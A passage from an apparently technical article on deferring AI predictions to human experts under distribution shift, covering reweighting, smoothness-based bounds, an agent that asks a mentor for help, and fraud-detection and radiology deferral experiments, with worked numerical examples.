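| Diseases diagnosed when absent | 27% (14–45) | 43% (25–62) | 21% (10–37) |
| Diseases missed when present | 39% (30–48) | 44% (35–54) | 46% (37–56) |

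Hiding the wrong predictions brought diagnostic accuracy nearly back to its level without AI, but the mix of errors changed. Clinicians who saw the deferral message missed 18% more diseases than clinicians without AI, though this increase was not statistically significant. They also left out 35% more of the treatments that patients needed, a statistically significant increase. However, they diagnosed fewer diseases that patients did not have.

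Because of this exchange, the effect of deferral on accuracy depends on how common the disease is. Taking the table's figures at face value, the message adds 7 missed diagnoses per hundred patients with the disease and removes 6 false diagnoses per hundred without it. These effects cancel out when about 46% of patients have the disease. If 10% have it, clinicians make about 5 fewer errors per hundred patients. If 80% have it, they make about 4 more. A hospital that checked only overall accuracy at a site where close to 46% of patients have the disease would conclude that deferral had no effect on its doctors, even though they were missing more disease.

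Jabbour and colleagues suggest several causes. Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction to mean that the disease was absent, even though they had to correctly answer a question on this point before continuing. The predictions still on the screen may have drawn their attention to the other diseases. Clinicians also rated cases as slightly harder when the model deferred (1.27 on a four-point scale, against 1.17 without AI), which may have prompted a slower style of reasoning that some research links to more diagnostic errors.

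The comparison between hiding and showing the wrong predictions is the strongest part of the study because it randomly assigned clinicians to one or the other. The comparison with no AI is weaker because those cases always came first, so practice or tiredness could have contributed to the differences. Clinicians also answered an online survey, with no patient in front of them, and continued to see the model's other predictions. A system that hands over a whole case without comment might have a different effect. A hospital should therefore measure its radiologist's competence while showing her the same message and information she will see in practice.

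Deferral also changes which cases reach the expert. Without AI, clinicians were right on 80% (75–85) of the judgements the model mostly got right, but on only 66% of those it mostly got wrong. The weighted average is about 77%, which would overstate clinicians' accuracy on deferred cases by 11 points if only the second group were deferred. A real deferral rule can't identify the model's mistakes in advance as the researchers could, so it would select hard cases less reliably. But the average will usually still be too high for the deferred cases if the cases that confuse the model also tend to confuse people.

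### A checklist for reusing an old estimate

Before it applies an old estimate of an expert's competence to a new setting, a hospital can work through these questions:

1. Do the old records contain the kinds of case that the expert will now receive? Compare them by patient group, scanner, disease and body part. For any kind that is missing, treat competence as unknown, however senior the expert.
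2. Did the estimate come from all cases or from deferred ones? If it came from all cases, recalculate it on those the rule would have deferred.
3. Are the same people reading under similar conditions? Compare hours, workload, batch length and whether readers learn how their cases turned out. Among 21 radiologists in *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms* (2008), those who received feedback were better at clearing healthy women. Years of experience and yearly volume showed no significant effect, so neither can replace a test.
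4. Did the expert work alone when the hospital measured her competence? If she will now see a deferral message or some of the model's predictions, measure it again with these on the screen.
5. Does the estimate separate missed disease from false alarms? If not, it can't show whether she has traded one error for the other, or what a change in how common the disease is will do to her accuracy.
6. How far could her accuracy fall before the model became the better choice? If she leads by 20 points on some kind of case, a drift of 5 points won't change who should read it. If she leads by 2, even a small drift could.
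7. Has she read a random sample of the new cases, with diagnoses that the hospital can confirm independently? If her old estimate was 90% and she gets 80 of 100 right, the 95% interval runs from about 71% to 87%, so the old figure no longer holds. If she gets 24 of 30 right, it runs from about 61% to 92%, and the hospital can't yet tell.

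## Bounding an expert's error from similar known cases

If a radiologist's records contain no newborns, they are no evidence of how well she reads newborns' scans. If newborns make up 8% of the scans at a new hospital and the deferral rule sends her all of them, her errors on those scans could add anywhere from 0 to 8 percentage points to the deferral loss. In general, an expert's errors on unfamiliar cases can add at most the share of all cases that are both unfamiliar and deferred. Leaving the newborns' scans to the model would not lower this worst case unless someone had tested the model on newborns.

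Collecting more data of the old kind doesn't help. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that two problems can match on all the old data and differ in a region that data doesn't cover, so no method that learns only from the old data can guarantee a low error on both. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) proves a similar result for every learning method and every sample size.

The hospital may not even be able to tell which cases are unfamiliar. *Local Support Learning* (2026) shows that no training objective computed on known data can reveal how much unfamiliar territory a detector wrongly accepts. In one example, the cases lie along a line, and a classifier that makes no training errors still accepts a stretch ten units long with no known cases.

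### Reweighting the old cases

The hospital can do better if the new site sees the same kinds of patient in different proportions. Write p(x) for how common case x is in the old data and q(x) for how common it is in the new data. The density ratio w(x) = q(x) / p(x) shows how much each old case should count:

error rate on new data = average over old data of w(x) · 1{wrong on x}

In the earlier example of the children's clinic, children went from a quarter of the scans to three quarters. Each child's scan in the old records gets a weight of 3, and each adult's a weight of 1/3. The radiologist errs on 28% of children's scans and 4% of adults', so her reweighted error is 0.25 × 3 × 28% + 0.75 × 1/3 × 4% = 22%. The hospital can calculate this without any diagnoses from the clinic, as long as her error rate on each kind of scan has not changed.

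A few large weights can make the estimate unreliable. Suppose newborns make up 0.2% of the old scans and 20% of the new ones, which gives each newborn a weight of 100. The radiologist errs on 50% of newborns' scans and 5% of others, so her true error at the new site is 14%. A sample of 1,000 old records would contain two newborns on average. With two in the sample, the estimate would be about 4% if she read both correctly, 14% if she misread one, and 24% if she misread both. By a common measure of effective sample size (the square of the summed weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights), these 1,000 records are equivalent to about 48 equally weighted ones. There is also roughly a one in seven chance that the sample contains no newborns, in which case the estimate would be about 4% with no sign that anything was missing.

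The hospital usually has to estimate the weights too. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much existing work assumes either that the density ratio has an upper limit or that it is known exactly.

Differences that have nothing to do with the diagnosis can also inflate the weights. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, point out that the ratio must describe every difference between the old and new data, even if only a few features determine the answer. If the new site's scanner produces brighter images, for example, brightness changes the weights even if it is irrelevant to the diagnosis. They propose learning a short description of each case that keeps what predicts the label, then computing weights from the descriptions. In their error bound, the length of the description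 replaces the number of original features. For functions of moderate smoothness (β = 2 in their notation), halving the bound takes about 23 times as much data with a description of five numbers, but 2^52 times as much with 100 original features.

Across six datasets, their method had the highest average accuracy of the four variants they compared. But a deferral system would need a description that also keeps the information that predicts the expert's mistakes. For example, a slightly blurred scan may have the same correct diagnosis as a sharp one but be harder for the radiologist to read. A description trained only on diagnoses could leave out the blur.

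Reweighting can also make a classifier worse. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) construct pairs of tasks that look the same in the available data, where reweighting before training greatly improves the classifier on one task and badly damages it on the other. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner show that even under very strong assumptions about how the old and new data are related, the number of cases required grows without limit as the range of possible cases grows. Most of the required cases can be new ones without labels, which are much easier to collect.

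*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) uses a different density ratio. This ratio compares the kinds of case the model does well on with those the expert does well on, and it doesn't correct an error estimate for a new mix of patients.

### When nearby cases justify deferral

Covariate shift alone guarantees very little, even when the old and new data look alike. Ben-David and colleagues place cases at equal intervals along a line, with the old data at odd positions and the new data at even ones. The correct label is 0 at odd positions and 1 at even ones. A classifier that is perfect on the old data then gets nearly all the new cases wrong. An expert could likewise be right at every odd position and wrong at every even one.

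*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) restates the theorems behind such examples and notes that the situation could be drastically different with some labelled cases from the new source. Without them, the hospital has to assume something about how competence varies between neighbouring cases.

The Lipschitz assumption limits how quickly it can vary. Write a(x) for the probability that the model is wrong on case x, e(x) for the probability that the expert is wrong, and d(x, x′) for the distance between two cases. The assumption is that, for every pair of cases:

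|a(x) − a(x′)| ≤ L_a · d(x, x′)
|e(x) − e(x′)| ≤ L_e · d(x, x′)

Suppose the hospital knows the error probabilities at one case x′, and calls them a′ for the model and e′ for the expert. At a new case a distance d away, the expert's error is at most e′ + L_e · d and the model's is at least a′ − L_a · d. Deferral is certain to be the better choice as long as the expert's highest possible error is below the model's lowest possible error, which means:

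d < (a′ − e′) / (L_a + L_e)

The right-hand side is the certified radius. If the expert errs on 10% of scans like the known one, the model errs on 40%, and both constants are 0.8, the radius is 0.30 / 1.6 = 0.1875. At that distance, the expert's error could have risen to 25% and the model's could have fallen to 25%. Farther away, deferral may still be right, but the hospital needs another reason to choose it, such as the expert's average accuracy. If the model is more accurate on the known case, swapping a′ and e′ in the formula gives the radius within which the model should not defer.

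Several known cases together can justify a decision that none of them justifies alone. Suppose a new scan lies 0.25 from the known case above, which is outside that case's radius. It also lies 0.10 from another known case, where the expert errs on 30% and the model on 42%, but the radius around that case is only 0.075. The first case implies that the expert's error on the new scan is at most 10% + 0.8 × 0.25 = 30%, and the second implies that the model's error is at least 42% − 0.8 × 0.10 = 34%, so deferral is right.

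A certified radius limits the risk of choosing the wrong decision-maker, but it doesn't guarantee that the expert is accurate. If the expert errs on 50% of known cases and the model on 80%, the radius is again 0.1875, and within it the expert could be wrong on up to 65% of cases.

The hospital also has to estimate a′ and e′, because a single record shows only whether each answer was right or wrong. Suppose it groups 50 very similar scans, on which the radiologist made 5 errors and the model made 20. The 95% intervals for their error rates are about 4% to 21% for her and 28% to 54% for the model. Using the unfavourable end of each interval cuts the radius from 0.1875 to about 0.04. With 500 scans and the same error rates, it would be about 0.14.

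### How much the deferral loss can rise

The same assumption limits how much the deferral loss can change when a whole population changes. The best rule gives each case to whoever is less likely to be wrong, so its loss on case x is min(a(x), e(x)). From one case to another, this loss can't change by more than the larger of the changes in a and e, so it is also Lipschitz, with constant L = max(L_a, L_e).

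The Wasserstein-1 distance W measures how far apart two populations are. If each population were a pile of earth spread over the range of possible cases, W would be the smallest average distance the earth would have to travel to turn the old pile into the new one. This transport pairs every bit of the old population with a bit of the new. Under covariate shift, the best rule's loss differs within each pair by at most L times the distance between them. Averaging over all the pairs gives:

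|best loss on new data − best loss on old data| ≤ L · W

With L = 0.8 and W = 0.05, the best rule's loss can change by at most 4 percentage points. This bound applies only to the average over all patients. A distance of 0.05 could mean that every patient differs a little from an old one, or that 5% of patients lie a full unit away and the rest are unchanged. In the second case, error on those 5% could rise by up to 80 points and account for the entire increase.

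A learned rule lacks this smoothness. Its loss jumps where it switches from the model to the expert, unless the two are equally accurate there, so a small change in the patients can send many of them to the wrong one. The hospital must therefore add the misallocation loss on the new data.

As in the bound by Narasimhan and colleagues, the errors in the rule's estimates limit that loss. Write â and ê for the estimates of a and e. If the rule defers a case it should have kept, ê is no higher than â although e is higher than a. The extra loss e − a is then at most |e − ê| + |â − a|. The same limit applies to a case it should have deferred, and the average over all new cases gives:

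OOD gap ≤ L · W + mean |â − a| + mean |ê − e|

The hospital can't observe either mean in advance because both are over the new data, but it could extend the smoothness assumption to the estimates. Suppose â and ê are off by 2 points on average in the old data, and also change by at most 0.8 points per unit of distance. An estimate's error can then grow by up to 1.6 points per unit, so on the new data each estimate could be off by 2 + 1.6 × 5 = 10 points. This raises the bound on the OOD gap from 4 points to 24. Most of the 24 points come from the possibility that the estimates are wrong about who is better on the new cases, even though they were good on the old ones.

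Under competence shift, the old a and e no longer describe the model and the expert. The loss on each kept case can rise by at most the change in the model's error, and the loss on each deferred case by at most the change in the expert's. The bound therefore holds again if the mean change in a and the mean change in e are added to it. If the radiologist's error rises by 3 points on every scan while the model's stays the same, the limit rises from 24 points to 27. Once the hospital has diagnoses for a sample of new scans, it can measure the three parts of the gap instead of relying on this worst case.

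*Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) presents a classical bound of similar form for a single classifier. The bound adds the average change in the correct answers to the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the two populations in the probability of any set of cases. This distance needs no smoothness assumption, but it ignores how far apart the cases are. If a new scanner made every image very slightly brighter, the new images might not exactly match any old ones. The total variation distance would then be 1 and the bound would allow any error rate, while the Wasserstein distance could be close to zero.

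Both kinds of bound have a problem where the old data contain no cases, because any value fits there. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) notes that some studies avoid this by assuming that the old data cover every kind of new case. The Lipschitz assumption instead fills in the missing values from neighbouring cases, so the bound is only as trustworthy as that extrapolation.

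### An agent that can ask a mentor

A related assumption supports guarantees for an AI agent that can ask for help while it learns. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, consider an agent that faces T cases one at a time. On each one it either acts or defers to an expert, called the mentor, who shows what they would do. Some mistakes are irreparable, and the agent aims to get through all T cases without making one. It never finds out how risky an action was, so it can learn only from the mentor's answers.

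Write μ(x, y) for the probability that action y avoids an irreparable mistake on case x, and π(x) for the action the mentor would take. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization":

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

The terms on the left compare two actions in the same case x, the mentor's own action for x and the action the mentor chose for another case x′. For example, if a doctor sent one patient for surgery, then sending a very similar patient for surgery should be almost as safe as whatever she would have chosen for the second patient.

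Local generalization follows from ordinary Lipschitz continuity if the mentor always takes the safest action. Suppose the safety of each fixed action changes by at most L per unit of distance. The mentor's action for x′ is then at most L · ‖x − x′‖ less safe on x than on x′. On x′, it is at least as safe as the mentor's action for x, whose own safety differs by at most L · ‖x − x′‖ between x′ and x. So on x, the mentor's action for x′ is at most 2L · ‖x − x′‖ less safe than the mentor's action for x, which is local generalization with constant 2L.

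If the mentor isn't required to be optimal, one of the two assumptions can hold without the other. A mentor who always took the same action, however dangerous, would satisfy local generalization with L = 0, because π(x) and π(x′) would be identical. Local generalization limits the loss from applying the mentor's advice to a similar case, but not how often that advice is wrong.

The agent mostly follows a standard learning algorithm. Before it acts, it looks for an earlier case where it asked the mentor and the mentor took the action it now proposes. If the nearest such case is farther away than a threshold ε, it asks the mentor. Otherwise it acts, and even a mistaken action lowers the chance of avoiding disaster by at most L · ε compared with the mentor's action. The agent also occasionally asks at random, which limits the number of mistakes.

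Plaut and colleagues prove that as T grows, the agent's total shortfall against the mentor and the share of cases on which it asks for help both approach zero. The proof requires that the mentor's policy belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. A later paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), extends the approach to settings where an action affects which cases come next. In those settings, the agent's average shortfall per step approaches zero.

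The agent may have to keep asking the expert for a very long time. The later paper's bound on the number of questions grows in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of cases and n is the number of features that describe each one. Ignoring the constants, an agent facing a million cases might ask the expert about roughly 3% of them if each case had one feature, 53% if it had ten and 93% if it had a hundred. The paper calls the bound "only barely sublinear" when n is large, and suggests that starting from existing records could improve it significantly.

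Plaut, Zhu and Russell also show that the agent needs both assumptions. If a single action can be fatal and risk can change without limit between neighbouring cases, the agent can't safely imitate even a simple mentor. They divide a line into many sections and let the mentor act differently in only one, chosen at random. An agent that asks the mentor about a vanishing share of cases will probably never ask in that section, and its first mistake ends the attempt.

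Local generalization is not enough if the mentor's policy is too complicated. For example, a line might have 10,000 sections where the right action in each is independent of the others, and an agent might have asked the mentor in almost none of them. With L = 1, a wrong action in a section where the agent hasn't asked adds on average only 1/40,000 to the risk of disaster. But over a million cases, the agent would guess wrong about 500,000 times, and its chance of avoiding disaster throughout would be about four in a million, while the mentor would have been perfectly safe.

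All the positive results compare the agent with its mentor. If a radiologist misreads 40% of newborns' scans, an agent that sends her all of those scans has no shortfall on them, because it does as well as she does. So the guarantee is useful only if the mentor is competent on the cases that look unfamiliar to the agent. For high-stakes uses, Plaut and colleagues recommend a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest that it may be better to avoid the application if no such mentor exists. They also assume that the mentor's policy is fixed, so the results don't cover a radiologist whose judgement changes when she is tired.

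### Whether the smoothness assumption is believable

To calculate a certified radius or a limit on the OOD gap, the hospital needs a value for L. It can use its records to rule out values that are too small, but never to confirm that a value is large enough. If the radiologist errs on 10% of one group of scans and 34% of another group 0.1 away, L_e must be at least 2.4, assuming sampling error doesn't explain the difference. Replacing 0.8 with 2.4 in the first example would halve the certified radius to about 0.094. The error rate could change even more steeply between the scans the hospital has, or among new scans unlike any it has seen. The agent that asks a mentor can run without knowing L, but the size of its guarantee still depends on L.

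L also depends on how distance is measured. Doubling every distance would halve L without changing the predictions, so what matters is which cases count as close. With Euclidean (straight-line) distance, covering ten features that each range from 0 to 1 would take more than seven million known cases, each with a certified radius of 0.1875. That count assumes a 30-point difference between the model and the expert at every known case. Describing each case with fewer features would require far fewer known cases, but might leave out a feature that affects the expert.

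The right distance for the expert may be wrong for the model. A distance based on how people see images would put the two similar-looking kinds of noise from Geirhos and colleagues' experiments close together, so L_a would have to be very large, because a network trained on one kind failed on the other. A distance based on the model's internal features could have the opposite fault and place a newborn's scan near an adult's, because those features omit the differences that make newborns hard for the radiologist.

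Training a system to make old and new data look alike doesn't solve this problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a common method that adjusts the features until a second classifier can no longer identify which source a case came from. This can shrink the measured distance between newborn and adult scans almost to zero, but it adds no information about how well anyone reads the newborn scans.

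Abrupt changes in risk are the hardest problem for the assumption of local generalization. Plaut and colleagues discuss a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk rose sharply above 3 mm, local generalization might fail for a description that treated size as a single number. They answer that a better description would represent the two spots as dissimilar, and that the agent needs only a way to measure how far a new case is from its nearest earlier ones, not the full description. But an accurate distance would have to reflect the jump at 3 mm, which the hospital may not know about. Plaut and colleagues accept that their algorithm relies on perfect distances, and compare this to having a perfect detector of out-of-distribution cases, which is still a major open problem.

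If the hospital knows where a jump lies, it can treat the two sides as separate groups and use the Lipschitz bounds within each. It can also loosen the bound for the whole population to allow for the jump. The best rule's loss can differ by as much as 1 between two cases on opposite sides, so the limit on its change becomes L · W plus the share of such pairs in the transport from old cases to new ones. With L = 0.8, W = 0.05 and 3% of pairs on opposite sides, the best rule's loss could rise by up to 7 points instead of 4. The hospital can't calculate that share for a jump that nobody has noticed.

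## Using an expert's average accuracy for unfamiliar cases

Smoothness bounds are no help with a case that lies far from everything in the hospital's records. If the radiologist's error can change by 0.8 per unit of distance, a known case two units away is consistent with any error rate at all. The hospital still has to give the scan to somebody, and it does know how often she has been right in the past. The averaging assumption is that this overall record is a fair estimate of her accuracy on an unfamiliar case:

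p_expert(unfamiliar x) ≈ past cases she got right / all her past cases

The formula ignores distance, so it gives the same number however strange the case is.

Pearson builds two deferral systems for bank fraud that fall back on an expert's average accuracy when a case resembles none the expert has answered before. Pearson argues that the estimate for such a case should reflect the expert's general proficiency, because people can still reason about causes and adapt, and uses the average as a heuristic for that proficiency. In the journal version (2026), Pearson and four co-authors present both systems as ways to switch policy when uncertainty is high, instead of applying one deferral strategy to every case.

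### Blending the estimate towards the average

The first system gives each case a density score s, which is close to 1 if the training data contain many similar cases and close to 0 if they contain none. It then adjusts the estimates for the model and the expert on the log-odds scale, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)) and σ converts log-odds back into a probability. Write z for the model's log-odds that an application is fraudulent, and g for the predicted log-odds that the expert will judge it correctly. The adjusted estimates are:

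model's probability of fraud = σ(s · z)
expert's competence = σ(s · g + (1 − s) · logit(average))

Pearson fits a separate density model for each expert, so s can differ between the two lines. The table uses a single s for simplicity. It shows a case where the model's initial confidence is 97% and the expert's predicted competence is 80%, compared with an average of 88%.

| Density score | Model's competence | Expert's competence | Who answers |
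|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 80% | Model |
| 0.75 | 93% | 82% | Model |
| 0.5 | 85% | 84% | Model |
| 0.25 | 70% | 86% | Expert |
| 0 | 50% | 88% | Expert |

The last row follows from the formulas. As s approaches 0, so does s · z, and σ(0) is one half. With two possible answers, the model's estimated competence is the larger of its two probabilities, so it also falls to one half. The expert's estimated competence approaches their average accuracy. If experts have enough time, any expert whose average exceeds one half will be preferred to the model on every highly unfamiliar case. With K possible answers, the softmax version lowers the model's estimated competence to 1/K, so with ten answers an expert would need an average of only 11% to be preferred.

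The model's 50% accuracy on these cases comes from shrinking its log-odds, not from measurement. The expert's accuracy would also shrink to 50% if the formula did not pull it towards the expert's average. Treating both alike would mean pulling the model's accuracy towards its own average, and if that average were 90%, the model would keep every very unfamiliar case. The allocation therefore depends on people handling unfamiliar cases better than models do, which image recognition experiments support for some models and contradict for others.

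When experts' time is limited, the system gives each expert a fixed number of cases and chooses the assignment with the highest expected number of correct answers. It puts the model's competence on a very unfamiliar case at 50%, so deferring that case to an expert who averages 88% appears to gain 38 percentage points. Deferring a familiar case on which the expert is at 95% and the model at 55% gains 40, so the familiar case takes priority and the unfamiliar one may stay with the model. Pearson regards this as a weakness and suggests letting the model's competence fall to zero instead of 50%. This would in effect ban the model from answering very unfamiliar cases, but zero could not be a literal estimate, because a model that was always wrong on a yes-or-no question would become perfect if someone reversed its answers.

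### Flagging cases that fit no known class

The second system imposes that ban with a density-based conformal test, which checks whether a new case is typical of either known class, fraudulent or legitimate applications. For each class, the test estimates how densely the training cases cluster around a given point, then sets a threshold using calibration cases held out from training. With a tolerance α of 2% and 500 fraudulent calibration cases, the threshold for the fraudulent class is the density that 490 of them reach. The test flags a new case if its density falls below the threshold for both classes.

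If the new data are like the old data, the test should flag at most about 2% of cases at this setting. A larger share suggests that the data have changed. The system chooses α and the assignments together for each batch of cases, and in Pearson's experiment α was between 0 and 5%.

An ordinary deferral rule handles the cases that pass the test. For flagged cases, the system ignores each expert's predicted competence and chooses the expert with the best average accuracy who still has time. It never assigns these cases to the model, however poor the experts' averages are. A second reason for this policy, according to Pearson, is that some organisations prefer or are required to have a person review unusual cases so that someone is accountable for the decision.

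### The fraud-detection experiment

Pearson tested both systems on a synthetic copy of a real bank's data, with a million applications to open an account over eight months. About 1% were fraudulent. A separate model flagged about 29,000 applications from the last five months as suspicious, and 12% of those were fraudulent. Pearson trained the systems on the first four of those months and tested them on the last.

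Pearson created unfamiliar cases by adding random noise to 20% of the test applications. The low, medium and high settings applied noise to every feature. Numbers typically moved by 1, 1.5 or 2 standard deviations, respectively, and categories had a 30%, 40% or 50% chance of switching at random. Two other settings applied the medium noise to only the numbers or only the categories.

Pearson also simulated the experts, creating 15 with different patterns of strengths. Each expert gave the correct label, flipped with a probability that depended on the application and the alert model's score. Between one and five experts worked in each scenario, taking 10% to 50% of the cases. Each had labelled all the training cases, or a fifth, a twentieth or a fortieth of them.

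The table compares the systems with three baselines: ordinary learning to defer, a rejection rule that applies the conformal test but picks an expert at random, and random assignment of cases. Five experts take 40% of the cases, and each has labelled a fifth of the training data. The figures are costs per 100 cases, where a missed fraud costs 1 and a wrongly rejected customer costs 0.056, so about 18 wrong rejections cost as much as one missed fraud.

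| Noise | Flagging | Blending | Learning to defer | Rejection | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 5.06 | 4.93 | 5.07 | 5.36 | 5.25 |
| Categories only | 4.81 | 4.80 | 5.07 | 5.23 | 5.31 |
| Low | 5.18 | 5.17 | 5.55 | 5.39 | 5.70 |
| Medium | 5.25 | 5.41 | 5.84 | 5.71 | 6.04 |
| High | 4.83 | 5.48 | 5.89 | 5.75 | 6.08 |

Under high noise, flagging has an 18% lower loss than ordinary learning to defer, a difference far larger than the sampling error. When only the numbers are noisy, the results in the first three columns are statistically indistinguishable. Flagging does best under high noise because it keeps unfamiliar cases away from the model, while blending leaves some with the model when experts are short of time. With a single expert who had labelled everything and took 20% of the cases, the loss under high noise was 6.11 for blending, 5.69 for the simple rejection rule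 and 5.30 for flagging.

The experiment favoured the averaging assumption in several ways. Pearson set the experts' typical cost equal to the model's cost on its training data, then added noise that hurt the model more than the experts. On the noisiest applications, the model was no better than chance at ranking fraudulent applications above legitimate ones. A real analyst would have to work from the same noisy application, whereas the simulated experts started from the correct label. Random noise is also not especially likely to produce the cases an expert is bad at, so the experts' accuracy on noisy cases was probably close to their average. The results therefore show how much averaging can gain when the assumption roughly holds, but they are weak evidence that it holds for people.

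Some of the gain may also have come from using the experts more. With one expert, full records and noise in the categories, the cost of ordinary learning to defer stayed at 5.18 as the permitted deferral rate rose from 30% to 50%, which suggests that the method did not use all of the expert's available time. At 50%, random assignment beat ordinary learning to defer under all five kinds of noise. With five experts taking 40% of the cases, the flagging system flagged only 1.4% of them when the noise was in the categories, too few to explain much of its advantage. Under high noise it flagged 17%, close to the 20% that Pearson had altered.

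### When the average is a fair estimate

Suppose a radiologist has been right on 88% of her past scans. She was right on 92% of the common kinds, which made up 90% of the scans, but on only 52% of the rare kinds, which made up the other 10%. The hospital now receives 1,000 unfamiliar scans that are as hard for her as the rare ones. Her average implies 120 errors, but she would make 480. A model that is right on 65% of these scans would make 350. If the scans were unfamiliar enough and capacity allowed, either of Pearson's systems would defer all 1,000 to her, and the hospital would make 130 more errors than if it had left them to the model.

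Her average accuracy can be much too high for the new scans and still lead to the right decision. If only half of the new scans were as hard as the rare ones, and the rest as easy as the common ones, she would make 280 errors. This is more than twice what her average implies, but fewer than the 350 the model would make if it is right on 65% of both kinds. Deferring all the scans to her is better than using the model until about two thirds of them are as hard as the rare ones.

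For any set of groups, write w for a group's share of past cases, w′ for its share of the unfamiliar ones and a for the expert's accuracy on it. Then:

average − true accuracy on unfamiliar cases = Σ (w − w′) · a

An expert's average accuracy on old cases matches her accuracy on new ones if both sets have the same mix of cases that are easy and hard for her, even if the new cases look nothing like the old. For example, scans from a new brand of scanner may be unfamiliar to the hospital's software but not to a radiologist who used that brand in her previous job, so her average might be a good estimate. It is more likely to be too high for scans of newborns if she has never been trained to read them. The density score would be low for both kinds of scan, because it measures how common a case is in the records, not in her experience. Cases that are rare in the records are often ones she has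 had little practice with, so her average will probably be too high more often than too low.

Average accuracy can also hide the more expensive kind of error. Since 12% of Pearson's alerts were fraudulent, an expert who approved every application would be 88% accurate on average but catch no fraud. Pearson gives costly errors more weight when training the predictors of competence, but the formula for average accuracy counts every case equally.

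### Averages over groups and panels

A hospital could replace the overall average with one for a narrower group of cases. Pearson mentions using the expert's accuracy on the new case's nearest neighbours. The hospital could also use her accuracy on the tenth of past scans with the lowest density scores. In the example above, that would give 52% instead of 88% if the rare scans were also the ones with the lowest scores. With 1,000 past scans, the estimate would be based on 100 scans and have a 95% interval of about 42% to 62%. This method still relies on an average, but it assumes the new scans are as hard as the unusual old ones rather than as hard as all the old ones.

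*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) chooses an expert based on which labels the model is uncertain about, rather than on a single overall average of each expert's accuracy. This could help when a scan might show either of two known diseases and one radiologist is good at telling them apart. It helps less with a case that fits no known class, because there is no short list of plausible labels to match with an expert's strengths.

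Comparing experts' average accuracy is risky if they have read different cases. Suppose a senior radiologist is right on 95% of easy scans and 75% of hard ones, while a junior colleague is right on 92% and 60%. If 80% of the senior's scans are hard and only 10% of the junior's are, their averages are 79% and about 89%. A rule that sends unfamiliar scans to the expert with the best average would send them to the junior, who is worse at both kinds. Recalculating both averages on the same mix of scans would correct this. The problem didn't arise in Pearson's experiment because each expert had labelled a random selection of the training cases.

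Averages can be even more misleading for a panel. Suppose three radiologists are each right on 92% of common scans and 52% of rare ones, as in the earlier example, and the hospital takes a majority vote. If their errors were independent across all scans, their average accuracy of 88% would make the majority right on 96.0% of scans. But all three find the rare scans harder. Even if their errors are independent within each kind of scan, the majority is right on 98.2% of common scans and 53.0% of rare ones, for an average of 93.7%.

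Based on its average accuracy, the panel would be expected to make 63 errors on 1,000 rare scans, but it would make 470. Voting removes most of the errors on common scans, which raises the panel's average, but almost none on rare ones. The average therefore overstates the panel's accuracy on rare scans by 41 percentage points, compared with 36 for a single radiologist. If all three radiologists had learned the same wrong reading of a rare scan, voting might not help at all. If each were right on only 40% of some kind of scan and their errors were independent, the majority would be right on 35%.

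### Why an average can beat a local estimate

The main argument for averaging is that an expert's record on one kind of case (a local record) is often too short to be reliable. An average over thousands of cases has little random error, but it is biased if the expert is better or worse than usual on that kind. If the expert's true accuracy on that kind is p, a local record of n cases is unbiased and has a mean squared error of p(1 − p)/n. For a precisely known average of 88%, the mean squared error is (0.88 − p)². Setting the two equal gives the number of cases beyond which the local record has the smaller error.

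| True accuracy on this kind of case | Local cases needed to match the average |
|---|---|
| 84% | 84 |
| 80% | 25 |
| 70% | about 7 |
| 52% | about 2 |

If the expert is only slightly worse than usual on some kind of case, her average can be the better estimate even when the hospital has dozens of local records, but if she is much worse, a couple of local records are more informative. The hospital doesn't know in advance how much worse she is, so it should look at even a short local record before relying on the average. If it uses an average over several years, it also assumes that the expert has not changed in that time.

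The fraud experiment gives this argument mixed support. Blending made the predictions of experts' competence better calibrated at every level of data, especially when each expert had labelled a fifth or a twentieth of the training cases. But better predictions did not always lead to better assignments. In about a fifth of the 240 scenarios for which Pearson lists costs, one of the three baselines had a lower average cost than both new systems, usually by a small margin. In about three quarters of those scenarios, each expert had labelled only a twentieth or a fortieth of the cases, which is where averaging should have helped most. One possible reason is that a predictor trained on very few answers already stays close to the expert's overall rate, so blending adds little.

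The hospital doesn't have to choose one estimate or the other. It can treat the average as a starting point worth m imaginary cases and update it with n real ones, of which the expert got k right:

estimate = (k + m · average) / (n + m)

With an average of 88%, m = 10 and a record of 3 right out of 6, the estimate is 74%. The choice of m determines how quickly a few bad results can pull the estimate below a good average. If the expert has never answered a case of the new kind, n is zero and the estimate equals the average, whatever value the hospital chose for m. *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer* (2025) also takes a Bayesian approach to modeling an expert's ability, with the aim of needing fewer of the expert's answers and using prior knowledge.

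## Testing a deferral rule on shifted data

A hospital can use its own data to imitate a new setting, rather than rely only on assumptions about new data. To do this, it has to hold out everything from one site, device or period, build the system on the rest, and test it on the held-out data. Holding out a random tenth of the scans would measure only in-distribution error, because those scans come from the same machines and patients as the other nine tenths.

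For each of 19 centres, Christiansen, Konuk and colleagues (2025), in *International multicenter validation of AI-driven ultrasound detection of ovarian cancer*, trained a model on data from the other centres only and tested it on the one left out. Results were inflated when they tested a model on a centre that had also supplied training data. *DeferredSeg* (2026) holds out each of four centres in turn to test a system that outlines the prostate on MRI scans and defers individual pixels to expert branches. The version with three experts gave the best outlines at every held-out centre while deferring only 4% to 6% of pixels.

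### The procedure

1. Hold out whole hospitals, devices or periods that resemble the change the system will face, and make sure that no patient appears on both sides. A later period from the same hospital can reveal competence shift, which a new site tested once may not.
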